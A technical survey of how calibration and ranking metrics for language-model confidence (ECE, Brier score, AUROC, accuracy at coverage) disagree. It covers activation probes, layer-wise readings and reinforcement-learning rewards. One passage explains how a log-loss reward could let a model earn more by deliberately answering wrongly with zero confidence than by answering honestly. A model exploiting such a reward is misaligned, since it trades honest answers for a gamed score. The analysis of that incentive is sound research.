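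The noise can cancel completely for ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin both before and after scaling, ECE equals mean confidence minus base accuracy each time, so the change in ECE equals the change in mean confidence and doesn't depend on the labels. If some bins switch from overconfident to underconfident, the noise cancels only partially.

LitCab's lower acc@50 on TriviaQA is less certain. The difference is 11 correct answers out of 500. If LitCab and the original confidence each kept 100 answers that the other dropped, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 answers, so a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

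The rise in cov@60 is even weaker evidence. At 201 answers, LitCab needs at least 121 right to exceed 60 percent. The original model must have had at most 120 right, or its coverage would be at least as high, so the two could differ by a single correct answer. Reporting accuracy at 10, 20 and 50 percent coverage would avoid this sensitivity to one answer.

Label smoothing lowered acc@50 by 0.198 on TriviaQA and by 0.133 on TruthfulQA. Both drops are more than three standard errors even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

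### Soft labels in ActCab

A follow-up, *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang, 2024), trains a probe explicitly for calibration. The method, ActCab, averages the last-layer activations over an answer's tokens and converts the average into a confidence with one linear layer and a sigmoid. Its simplest version minimises the squared difference between this confidence and the correctness label, which is the Brier score on the training answers.

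They argue that labels of 0 and 1 push the probe towards extreme confidences, so they replace them with *soft labels*. First they split the training answers into several folds and give each answer a confidence from a probe trained on the other folds. Then they sort the answers into ten bins by this confidence, as for ECE, and label each answer with the accuracy of its bin. They train the final probe to minimise the squared difference between its confidences and these labels.

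In the ten-answer example with five bins, answers 1, 2 and 3 would all get the label 0.67. This soft label is a sensible confidence for the group, but the probe no longer learns that answer 3 was the wrong one. Squared error on the original labels already has its minimum at the true probability, so soft labels shouldn't be necessary with unlimited data. They presumably help by reducing overfitting on small training sets.

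| Confidence | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA Brier | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitCab | 0.081 | 0.203 | 0.105 | 0.206 |
| ActCab, labels of 0 and 1 | 0.109 | 0.204 | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| ActCab, soft labels | 0.080 | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.177 |

On TruthfulQA, soft labels cut ECE by more than two thirds but hardly affect the Brier score. Much of this difference arises because the Brier score squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while ECE averages their absolute sizes. If the gaps are similar in size, an average gap of 0.08 adds only about 0.006 to the Brier score, so removing it entirely can't improve the score by much more than that. ECE is therefore more sensitive to changes in calibration when a model is already fairly well calibrated.

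A perfectly calibrated probe whose confidences filled only two bins would also get an ECE of about 0.025 on 420 questions by chance alone. Such a narrow range would leave little room for ranking answers. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang evaluated the confidences only with ECE and the Brier score, so readers can't tell whether ActCab filters out wrong answers any better.

The comparison with LitCab needs some caution because Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang may have tested ActCab on a different sample of answers. Their numbers for the older methods are identical to those in the LitCab paper, so they probably copied them. On WikiQA, another question set, ActCab's Brier score is 0.104 against LitCab's 0.212, but the gap in ECE is smaller, 0.046 against 0.075. A difference in base accuracy could explain the large gap in Brier score. On Natural Questions, ActCab has the better (lower) ECE, 0.056 against 0.101,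 but the worse Brier score, 0.179 against 0.169.

### A probe with good ranking and poor calibration

Newer probes show the same split between ranking and calibration. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, built one from *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. Each of a model's many attention heads spreads weights that add up to 1 over the tokens before the current one. If there are $T$ of them, the divergence of these weights from an even spread is

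$$\log T - H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the weights. It is zero when a head attends equally to everything and largest when it attends to a single token. Averaging over the tokens of the answer gives one number per head, and a logistic regression predicts from all of these numbers whether the answer is right. A penalty on the weights makes the regression ignore most heads.

| Model | TruthfulQA AUROC | TruthfulQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE |
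|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.906 | 0.224 | 0.846 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.906 | 0.201 | 0.835 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.891 | 0.219 | 0.835 | 0.059 |

Judging by AUROC, the probe works better on TruthfulQA. Judging by ECE, it works much better on TriviaQA. (The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical on every measure, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying mistake.)

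Sample size explains part of the difference. Each random seed used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 272 from TruthfulQA, and the probe was tested on a fifth of them at a time. If van Dijk computed ECE separately on each fifth, a perfectly calibrated probe with evenly spread confidences would average about 0.05 on TriviaQA's 400 questions and 0.14 on TruthfulQA's 54. Most of the TriviaQA value and more than half of the TruthfulQA value could then be noise. Van Dijk also attributes the higher ECE partly to the small sample.

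Some real miscalibration on TruthfulQA probably remains. The probe for Qwen3-4B can easily overfit because it has more than 1,000 heads to choose from and only about 218 answers to learn from. A calibration map fitted on more graded answers might correct the confidences without changing AUROC, but TruthfulQA has few questions left for this.

The tasks also differed between the two benchmarks. On TruthfulQA the models chose a letter from a list of options, and on TriviaQA they wrote a short answer, which counted as right if it contained an accepted name. Some of the TriviaQA signal may have simple causes. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 for the Llama model, which van Dijk treats as a weak reverse correlation. Reversing the score gives 0.64, so preferring short answers would filter out a fair number of errors. Attention over the question alone, before the model had written anything,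 had an AUROC of 0.77.

### Rewarding correctness, calibration or ranking

Developers can also train the whole model on one of these metrics, instead of taking the confidence from an already trained model or from a small layer added to it. A disagreement between metrics then affects how the model behaves. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards for reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question many times and states a confidence each time.

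The first, RLVR, pays 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. It ignores the stated confidence. The second is RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) because rewarding only correctness encourages guessing and tends to make calibration worse. It subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the RLVR reward. If an answer has a probability $\pi$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected reward is

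$$\pi - \big[(p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)\big] = \pi^2 - (p-\pi)^2.$$

The best confidence is $p=\pi$, and the model then earns $\pi^2$, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that replacing the squared error in RLCR's reward with log loss would make some honest answers score lower than deliberate mistakes. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 and receive a reward of 0. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct would receive $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, and honest answers would average above 0 only when that chance exceeded about 65 percent. The guide attributes RLCR's protection against this to the Brier score being bounded between 0 and 1. The weight on the squared error also matters, because if the reward subtracted twice the squared error, an honest answer with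 less than a 50 percent chance of being correct would again score lower on average than a deliberate mistake.

The third reward, RLSR, is Luo and colleagues' own and comes from AURC. The training program pools the answers to many questions and sorts them by stated confidence. With $n$ answers in the pool, the one in position $i$ from the top earns

$$\pm\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{1}{k},$$

with a plus sign if it is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. These are the weights that errors have in AURC, apart from a constant factor. AURC itself only counts errors, and Luo and colleagues added the positive rewards so that the model also learns from right answers. Four of the ten answers show how the rewards differ:

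| Answer | Confidence | Label | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | −0.72 | −1.43 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

RLSR uses only the order of the confidences, so it doesn't train the model to be right 80 percent of the time when it states a confidence of 0.80. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has a positive expected reward in every position, and the reward is largest in the top position. Stating the highest possible confidence therefore maximizes the expected reward, as it would under absolute error.

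Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on 20,000 questions from a version of HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The modified version leaves out some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested the models on HotPotQA and on other benchmarks, including 2,000 TriviaQA questions:

| Reward | HotPotQA AURC | HotPotQA ECE | HotPotQA acc@50 | TriviaQA AURC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA acc@50 |
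|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.378 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.586 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.418 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.578 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.504 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.600 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.572 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.678 |

RLCR has by far the best ECE, while RLSR has the best AURC and acc@50. On TriviaQA, RLCR cut the untrained model's ECE from 0.37 to 0.09, but its acc@50 is only 0.014 higher than the untrained model's, which is within sampling error. RLSR's acc@50 is 0.078 higher than RLCR's, a difference well outside sampling error.

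Luo and colleagues also compared confidences on the HotPotQA questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, so that differences in accuracy couldn't affect the result. RLVR's mean confidence was 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones. RLCR's means were 0.45 and 0.39, which is close to constant, and RLSR's were 0.89 and 0.52.

They conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction (answering only when confidence is high enough). The ten-answer example supports both claims, because the constant score is calibrated but useless for selection, and the scores of 0.99 and 0.90 select perfectly despite being badly calibrated.

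### How strong the evidence for RLSR is

The results favour RLSR overall, but its advantage depends on several choices in the experiment. The table above uses answers generated without randomness. When Luo and colleagues sampled answers with five random seeds, RLSR's lead over RLCR in AURC on HotPotQA shrank from 0.07 to 0.03, which is still larger than the variation between seeds. On four benchmarks graded by an LLM judge, the lead was 0.04 with the original judge and 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b.

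Training with batches of 32 questions instead of 48 raised RLSR's average AURC on the unfamiliar benchmarks from 0.41 to 0.47, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.46. Most of the increase came from mathematics problems. Luo and colleagues didn't retrain RLCR with the smaller batches, so its AURC might have risen too.

The method of measuring confidence made at least as much difference as the reward. With confidence measured by agreement among eight answers, the RLVR model had an AURC of 0.37 on HotPotQA, better than the 0.44 of RLSR with stated confidence. RLSR with agreement had an AURC of 0.35. Agreement requires eight answers per question, so RLSR with stated confidence may still be the better choice when computation is limited.

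They also tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with thresholds chosen to reach 75 percent accuracy on 1,272 validation questions. On the 1,273 test questions, RLSR was right on 78.9 percent of the answers it kept and RLCR on 72.2 percent, below the target. RLSR kept only 3.0 percent of its answers and RLCR 1.4 percent, which works out at 30 right out of 38 and 13 right out of 18. If one more of those 18 answers had been right, RLCR would have been above the target too, so this test is very weak evidence of which method controls errors better.

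### The case for calibration

The claim that calibration isn't sufficient is true of calibration as ECE measures it. But RLCR rewards a low Brier score, and the confidences with the lowest expected Brier score are the true probabilities. Ranking answers by these probabilities also gives the lowest expected AURC. Suppose two answers have chances of 0.90 and 0.60 of being right. AURC gives errors more weight the higher they rank, so if the 0.60 answer ranks above the 0.90 one, the likelier error gets more weight, and swapping the two lowers the expected AURC. Repeating such swaps sorts all the answers by their true probability.

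Luo and colleagues write that calibration and selection coincide perfectly only when every right answer has a confidence of 1 and every wrong one a confidence of 0. Assigning those confidences requires knowing which answers are right. Even without that knowledge, a model that stated the true probability that each answer is right would be perfectly calibrated, and no other ranking based on the same information would have a lower expected AURC.

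RLCR's weak ranking in their experiment may therefore be due to a failure in training rather than a flaw in its objective. The model may have been stuck with a few common confidence values, the problem Wang and colleagues identified. In their experiment, RLCR did improve ranking on TriviaQA.

RLCR does not improve calibration on every benchmark. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that it greatly improves calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and in Luo and colleagues' tests it lowered average ECE on the unfamiliar benchmarks from 0.40 to 0.23. But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.40. The model was right on about 90 percent of the half of its answers it was most confident in, so it must have become severely underconfident.

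Calibrated values are useful in ways that a ranking isn't. Someone who asks a single question has nothing to rank the answer against, so they can only interpret the number itself. If the number is a true probability, each user can choose a threshold based on how they weigh a wrong answer against no answer. With only a ranking, each user needs graded answers to find the threshold that gives the accuracy they want. Calibration usually needs graded answers too, but once a map from scores to probabilities has been fitted, it works for every threshold.

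Developers may not have to choose between ranking and calibration, because they could train for ranking and then calibrate with an increasing map, which keeps the order. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested whether disagreement between copies of a small model stored at different numerical precision reveals its errors. Simple maps fitted on separate data improved calibration more than any of the disagreement scores. The maps reduced the ECE of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.181 to between 0.014 and 0.032, without extra computation when the model answers. Luo and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the RLVR model, where it left the risk-coverage curve unchanged, so the ECE that RLSR could reach after calibration is unknown.

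Even after calibration, predictions with the same confidence can differ in how likely they are to be wrong, as the film and sport answers showed and *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) points out. The calibration map may also fail on new questions. Terven and colleagues fitted a logistic calibration on TriviaQA and applied it to Natural Questions without refitting, and they warn that the calibration has no finite-sample guarantee after such a change of dataset.

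## How the metrics behave across a model's layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activations at every token. The output matrix then turns the last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. An evaluator with access to the activations can compute a confidence at any layer and plot accuracy at coverage, ECE and the Brier score against depth. The layer that does best on one metric can do poorly on another.

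### Two ways to read a layer

The *logit lens*, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats layer $k$ as if it were the last one. It applies the model's output matrix $W$ to that layer's activations $h_k$:

$$\text{probabilities}_k = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{Norm}(h_k)\big).$$

Softmax turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies just before its output. The logit lens needs no training or graded answers. But the model learned $W$ only for reading the last layer, so the probabilities from early layers may mean little.

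The alternative is to train a separate probe on each layer. A probe can use information that the output matrix misses, but it doesn't produce an answer.

The logit lens produces an answer at every layer, because some token always has the highest probability. An evaluator therefore has to state whether the correctness label refers to that layer's own answer or to the model's final answer. For example, layer 20 might give option B a probability of 0.40 and option A 0.30, while the last layer correctly chooses A. Scoring layer 20 on its own answer gives a confidence of 0.40 and a label of 0, so the squared error is 0.16. Scoring it on the final answer gives a confidence of 0.30 and a label of 1, so the squared error is 0.49.

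Labels that mark whether each layer's own answer is correct are useful for stopping the computation early and using that answer. But they make base accuracy change with depth, which affects both accuracy at coverage and the Brier score. With labels for the final answer, base accuracy is the same at every layer, so any difference between layers comes from the confidences. Final-answer labels are better for detecting hallucinations because the final answer is what users see.

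### A layer with no signal can have the best ECE

If the activations at some layer contain no information about whether the answer is correct, a probe can do no better than give every answer the same confidence. Squared error and log loss, the usual choices for training probes, are strictly proper, so the best constant is the base accuracy $a$, and the probe learns to output it. Its expected Brier score is $a(1-a)$, its expected acc@50 is $a$ if the evaluator breaks ties at random, and its ECE is zero apart from sampling error.

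Sampling error makes the problem worse. If $a$ is 0.60, the constant confidence has an average ECE of about 0.01 on 1,000 test questions, because all the answers fall into one bin. A perfectly calibrated probe with confidences spread evenly over ten bins averages about 0.03. An evaluator who chose the layer with the lowest ECE would therefore tend to choose the useless layer with constant confidence, even if every layer were perfectly calibrated.

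The logit lens can behave differently. The following table assumes four options, a final accuracy of 0.60, and a layer without signal that spreads its probability evenly:

| Reading of the layer | Confidence | Label belongs to | acc@50 | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.60 | Final answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Logit lens, four options | 0.25 | Layer's own answer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 |
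| Logit lens, four options | 0.25 | Final answer | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Logit lens, whole vocabulary | About 0 | Final answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The same lack of knowledge can produce an ECE of 0 or 0.60, depending on the reading and the label. The second row also has the best Brier score, because when a layer guesses among four options, its answers are usually wrong and all have low confidence.

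A real probe learns to output the constant only if something, such as a penalty, keeps its weights small. With thousands of activations and a few hundred graded answers, an unrestricted probe can fit the training labels perfectly by chance. Its confidences on new answers might then be close to 0 or 1 and unrelated to correctness. If half of those answers were right, ECE and the Brier score would both be about 0.50. The same layer could therefore have the best or the worst ECE of any layer, depending on how the evaluator trained the probe.

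### Confidence can change scale with depth

Even when several layers rank the answers identically, their confidences can be more or less extreme. Take the ten-answer example and multiply the log-odds of every confidence by a constant, as a layer with larger logits might do. The labels stay the same, and ECE uses five equal-width bins:

| Imaginary layer | Confidences | acc@50 | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
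| Early | 0.50 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Middle | Log-odds halved | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.208 |
| Late | Original | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.210 |
| Last | Log-odds times four | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.281 |

ECE is lowest at the early layer, which has no information. The Brier score is lowest at the middle layer, by a margin too small to matter. Accuracy at 50 percent coverage is the same at the last three layers because they rank the answers in the same order. An increasing calibration map could make those three layers identical, but it couldn't improve the early one. Comparing Brier scores after calibration on separate data is therefore a better way to tell which layer has the most information.

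### Late layers can correct overconfidence

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They scored each layer on its own answer. For the small model Phi-2, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25 percent in the early layers, began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. ECE rose after layer 25, peaked around layer 28 and then fell towards the end of the network. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B showed similar trends.

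Joshi and colleagues call the last stage a *confidence correction phase*. Accuracy hardly changes during it, so if the model is overconfident throughout, the fall in ECE is just a fall in average confidence. This doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in the last layers. The paper reports accuracy, ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, none of which measures that separation.

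They also looked for a direction in the activations that produces the correction. They took the change from each layer to the next over the last three layers, scaled each change to length 1 and averaged them. Adding a small multiple of this average to Phi-2's activations lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction found on humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, but the direction found in Phi-2 did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2. The added vector might act much like a temperature, making every confidence less extreme, which would help with calibration but not with filtering.

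The correction phase is clearest on questions that test knowledge. On reasoning tasks, accuracy keeps rising through the layers, which makes changes in calibration hard to separate from changes in accuracy. The study covers only single-token answers, so it doesn't show whether the same phase occurs when a model writes a name or a sentence.

### When an earlier layer is better calibrated

For questions in languages other than English, the last layer may not be the best calibrated. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMMLU (a translated version of MMLU in 15 languages) and Belebele (a reading test in 122). They used the probability that each layer gave to the model's final answer, so the correctness labels at every layer refer to that answer.

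On English questions, ECE improved steadily with depth and was best at the last layer. For most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a model built for many languages. Zhou and colleagues then used validation data to select the layer with the lowest average ECE. These are the test results, averaged over languages, before and after isotonic regression:

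| Model and benchmark | Layer | ECE | Brier | AUROC | ECE, calibrated | Brier, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MMMLU | Last | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.202 | 0.226 |
| | Selected | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.714 | 0.131 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3, Belebele | Last | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.690 | 0.111 | 0.191 |
| | Selected | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.713 | 0.124 | 0.174 |
| Aya, MMMLU | Last | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.683 | 0.092 | 0.220 |
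| | Selected | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.667 | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Aya, Belebele | Last | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.729 | 0.083 | 0.164 |
| | Selected | 0.154 | 0.201 | 0.668 | 0.140 | 0.190 |

Before calibration, the selected layer has the better ECE in all four comparisons. For Aya on Belebele, the improvement is tiny, while the Brier score gets worse and ranking, as measured by AUROC, gets considerably worse. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would miss both losses.

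In the calibrated columns, Llama 3's selected layer still has a better Brier score than its last layer, so it seems to contain more information about which answers are right. For Aya, the last layer is better on every measure after isotonic regression is applied to both layers. Its higher ECE before calibration came mostly from the scale of its scores, which a simple map can correct without access to the model's internals.

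The calibrated ECE values remain fairly high because Zhou and colleagues fit one map for all languages but measure the error within each language. Their best method, which chooses a set of layers and fits a map separately for each language, reduced ECE on MMMLU to 0.031 for Llama 3. But adding the map to the same layers lowered AUROC from 0.729 to 0.691, perhaps because isotonic regression creates ties between scores.

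### Where ranking peaks on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

Layer studies on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have mostly measured ranking. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of logit-lens probabilities at every layer for the outputs of the attention step and the feed-forward step that follows it, and for the running total that the layer passes on. A small network then combines these entropies to predict whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.911 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.886 for Llama-3-8B and 0.810 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen, an ordinary probe on activations did slightly better, at 0.830.

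When measured at one layer at a time, the entropy of the running total was most informative at a depth that varied with the model and the benchmark. This depth was in the early or middle layers for some tasks that supply a text to read, but only near the last layer for TriviaQA.

Trained probes give different results from the logit lens. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, trained a small network on each layer's activations at the last token of the answer. AUROC peaked at an intermediate layer on all of their datasets, including TriviaQA, although the exact layer varied. One likely reason for the difference is that the logit lens can only detect uncertainty once it affects the model's word probabilities, which happens in late layers, while a probe can detect it earlier in another form. The best layer therefore depends on the reading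 method as well as the model.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes on three models stored at reduced precision and tested them on TruthfulQA. The best linear probe for each model had an AUROC of 0.914 for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 13 of 32, 0.904 for Mistral-7B at layer 16 of 32, and 0.915 for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 19 of 28. Adding hidden layers to the probe raised these values by at most 0.010, so a linear probe captures nearly all of the signal that the larger probe found.

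For each question, Aiersilan had the models read one true and one false answer from the benchmark, so these probes did not judge the models' own answers. This makes the comparison with agreement among samples uninformative. Agreement shows how uncertain a model is about a question, so it gives the true and the false answer to that question the same score. Its AUROC was about 0.50, and would have been even if agreement were an excellent signal for answers that the model had written.

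The probes may also have used the stylistic cues that let simple classifiers tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. Those cues could be easiest to read from a middle layer, whether or not that layer contains any information about truth. *PARALLAX* (2026) raises a related concern about MedHallu, a medical benchmark whose answer pairs were written by GPT-4 with access to the reference answer. On that benchmark, one detection method picked up agreement with the surface of the text rather than hallucination.

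The choice of layer doesn't always matter much. On Aiersilan's artificial true and false statements, several late layers tied with an AUROC of 1.000, so reporting any one of them as the peak is arbitrary. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also finds the signal spread over a band of neighbouring layers. If the curve is nearly flat within such a band, naming a single best layer implies more precision than the data support.

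### Scores that use all the layers

Some methods avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, track the running sum of the feed-forward outputs across layers. They describe this path with features such as the size of each step, whether it points the same way as the previous step, and whether it points towards the end of the path. A logistic regression combines these features with the probability of the chosen option.

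The tests covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and five sets of four-option questions, which did not include TriviaQA or TruthfulQA. In 41 of the 45 combinations, AURC was lower than with the option's probability alone. The gains were largest where that probability ranked answers badly. On MMLU, AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.111 to 0.109 for Qwen2.5-14B. The answers were the same under both scores, so the improvement must come from better ranking.

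The scores are unlikely to be calibrated probabilities, despite the word "calibrated" in the title, because Eusebi and colleagues trained the regression with a loss that gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, a probe with no signal would output 0.50 instead of the base accuracy of 0.90, so its ECE would be 0.40. That doesn't affect AURC, their main metric, but anyone who wanted a good ECE or Brier score would have to fit a calibration map first.

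Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare the layers with one another. They turn each layer's activations into a probability distribution with softmax, then measure how far every layer's distribution diverges from every other layer's. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per answer, from which a set of decision trees predicts correctness. They compared this method with an ordinary probe on a range of datasets that included TriviaQA. One of their metrics was AUPRC, which measures ranking like AUROC but depends on how common errors are. The other was one minus the Brier score, so higher is better on both. The table shows the new method's result minus the probe's:

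| Model | AUPRC, same dataset | 1 − Brier, same dataset | AUPRC, other datasets | 1 − Brier, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.014 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.017 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.043 |

On the dataset used for training, the probe ranks answers slightly better but the new method has the better Brier score, so which method looks better again depends on the metric. Badash and colleagues did not calibrate either method afterwards, and a calibration map fitted on separate answers might remove the probe's disadvantage in Brier score.

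Their Brier results may contain a mistake, however. They also trained both methods on Qwen3-14B and applied them to a compressed version of the same model. On mathematics problems, the probe's value was 0.04, which would mean a Brier score of 0.96. A probe scores that badly only if it gives almost every right answer a confidence near 0 and almost every wrong one a confidence near 1. Reading the values as ordinary Brier scores, for which lower is better, doesn't resolve the problem, because the methods' scores of 0.60 and 0.64 on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, would then be far worse than the 0.25 from a constant confidence of 0.50. The differences in AUPRC, which are small, are safer evidence.

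### Choosing a layer without looking at the test answers

A study that tests every layer and reports the best one will overstate that layer's performance, because the highest score is partly due to chance. With 32 equally good layers and independent errors, the best result would lie about two standard errors above the true value. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller.

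This could matter in Aiersilan's TruthfulQA results. Aiersilan used 80 of the 400 answers for testing and appears to have chosen the best layer by its AUROC on those 80. An AUROC of 0.91 then has a standard error of about 0.03, so the signal is well above chance, but the test is too small to show whether layer 13 is better than layer 16.

Selecting a layer by its score can make it look much better calibrated than it is. For example, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3 mathematics problems in eight languages and measured confidence as the average gap between the two most probable tokens. They chose the best layer for each language using the same problems they scored, which reduced ECE from 0.425 to 0.051 for French and from 0.660 to 0.016 for Bengali.

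The Bengali result seems to come from an uninformative layer like the one described above. The model solved only 18 percent of the problems, so a layer that gave every answer a confidence near 0.18 would have an ECE near zero. The reported accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per language. With so few problems, even a constant confidence equal to the model's true accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.03. The ECE of 0.016 is therefore probably due to some luck and to confidences that were all quite similar. Zhou and colleagues don't report the Brier score or AUROC for this test, either of which would show whether the layer could separate right answers from wrong ones.

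They also ran a fairer test, choosing a single layer on validation data and averaging over 20 random splits. On the mathematics problems, this still lowered average ECE from 0.355 to 0.242. On MKQA, a set of open-ended factual questions more like TriviaQA, average ECE only fell from 0.244 to 0.242, and ECE on the English questions rose from 0.155 to 0.250.

Wang and colleagues looked for rules that choose a layer automatically. Their own rule, FEPoID, uses *intrinsic dimension*, an estimate of how many numbers would be enough to describe the activations at a layer. This quantity usually peaks in the middle of the network and often again, higher, near the end. FEPoID picks the first peak that isn't just a small bump on a continuing rise. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA for the layers that different rules selected:

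| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss of the probe | 0.786 | 0.850 |
| FEPoID | 0.752 | 0.850 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.707 | 0.787 |
| Most consistent training gradients | 0.557 | 0.701 |

A bad rule for choosing the layer can lose most of the signal. Choosing by validation loss does at least as well as FEPoID on TriviaQA. Over five question-answering datasets, both rules average 0.725 for Llama, while for Mistral validation loss averages 0.846 and FEPoID 0.853. FEPoID has a clearer advantage on summaries, where it averages 0.771 for Mistral, compared with 0.712 for validation loss. It needs no labels, but this saves little work when the evaluator must grade answers anyway to train the probe.

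The results also depend on which token the evaluator reads. The Llama model often kept writing after it had answered, sometimes contradicting itself, until it reached the 30-token limit. Wang and colleagues got better results for every detection method when they kept only the first sentence. A poor result at some layer may therefore be due to the choice of token rather than the layer.

Averaging several layers also reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* proposes scoring each layer by cross-validation, in which probes train on part of the training data and predict the rest, and then averaging the probes from the best layers. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, averaging all layers whose validation ECE was lower than the last layer's gave a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than the single selected layer in all four comparisons. Averaging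 tends to make probabilities less extreme, so the result may still need calibration.

### Transfer to other questions

A layer and a probe that work on one set of questions may fail on another. Yang and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on each of three others. Mean AUROC was 0.848 for TriLens and 0.678 for an ordinary probe on activations. This supports the idea that a few numbers per layer transfer better than thousands of raw activations, which give a probe more chances to learn the peculiarities of one dataset. Badash and colleagues' small AUPRC gains on unfamiliar datasets also support it. Eusebi and colleagues had less success, as their method beat the option's probability in only some combinations when they left one dataset out of training.

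The choice of layers may transfer more easily than the confidences. Zhou and colleagues report that sets of layers chosen on Belebele still gave good calibration on MMMLU. But both are multiple-choice tests, while TriviaQA and TruthfulQA differ much more from each other in the form of their answers and the causes of errors.

Good transfer in AUROC is also weak evidence of good transfer in ECE or the Brier score. TRACE+, for example, kept its AUROC on TruthfulQA when Xu and colleagues fitted it on other tasks, but its Brier score more than doubled.

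### What nobody has measured

None of these studies reports accuracy at coverage, ECE and the Brier score layer by layer on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues plot AUROC by layer for TriviaQA, and Aiersilan does the same for TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues plot ECE by layer, but mainly for MMLU.

The AUROC curves can't replace the missing ones. The last three imaginary layers in the ten-answer example all have an AUROC of 0.80, but their ECE ranges from 0.14 to 0.33. Yang and colleagues and Aiersilan also balanced their data so that about half of the answers were right. A model's own answers would usually have a different base accuracy, which would change acc@50 and the Brier score even if AUROC stayed the same.

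The experiment would take relatively little work on TriviaQA. An evaluator could grade each final answer once, store the activations from all layers, and fit a probe and a calibration map for each layer on separate questions. The evaluator would then choose the layer with the lowest Brier score on validation data and compute all three metrics on the test questions for that layer and the last one.

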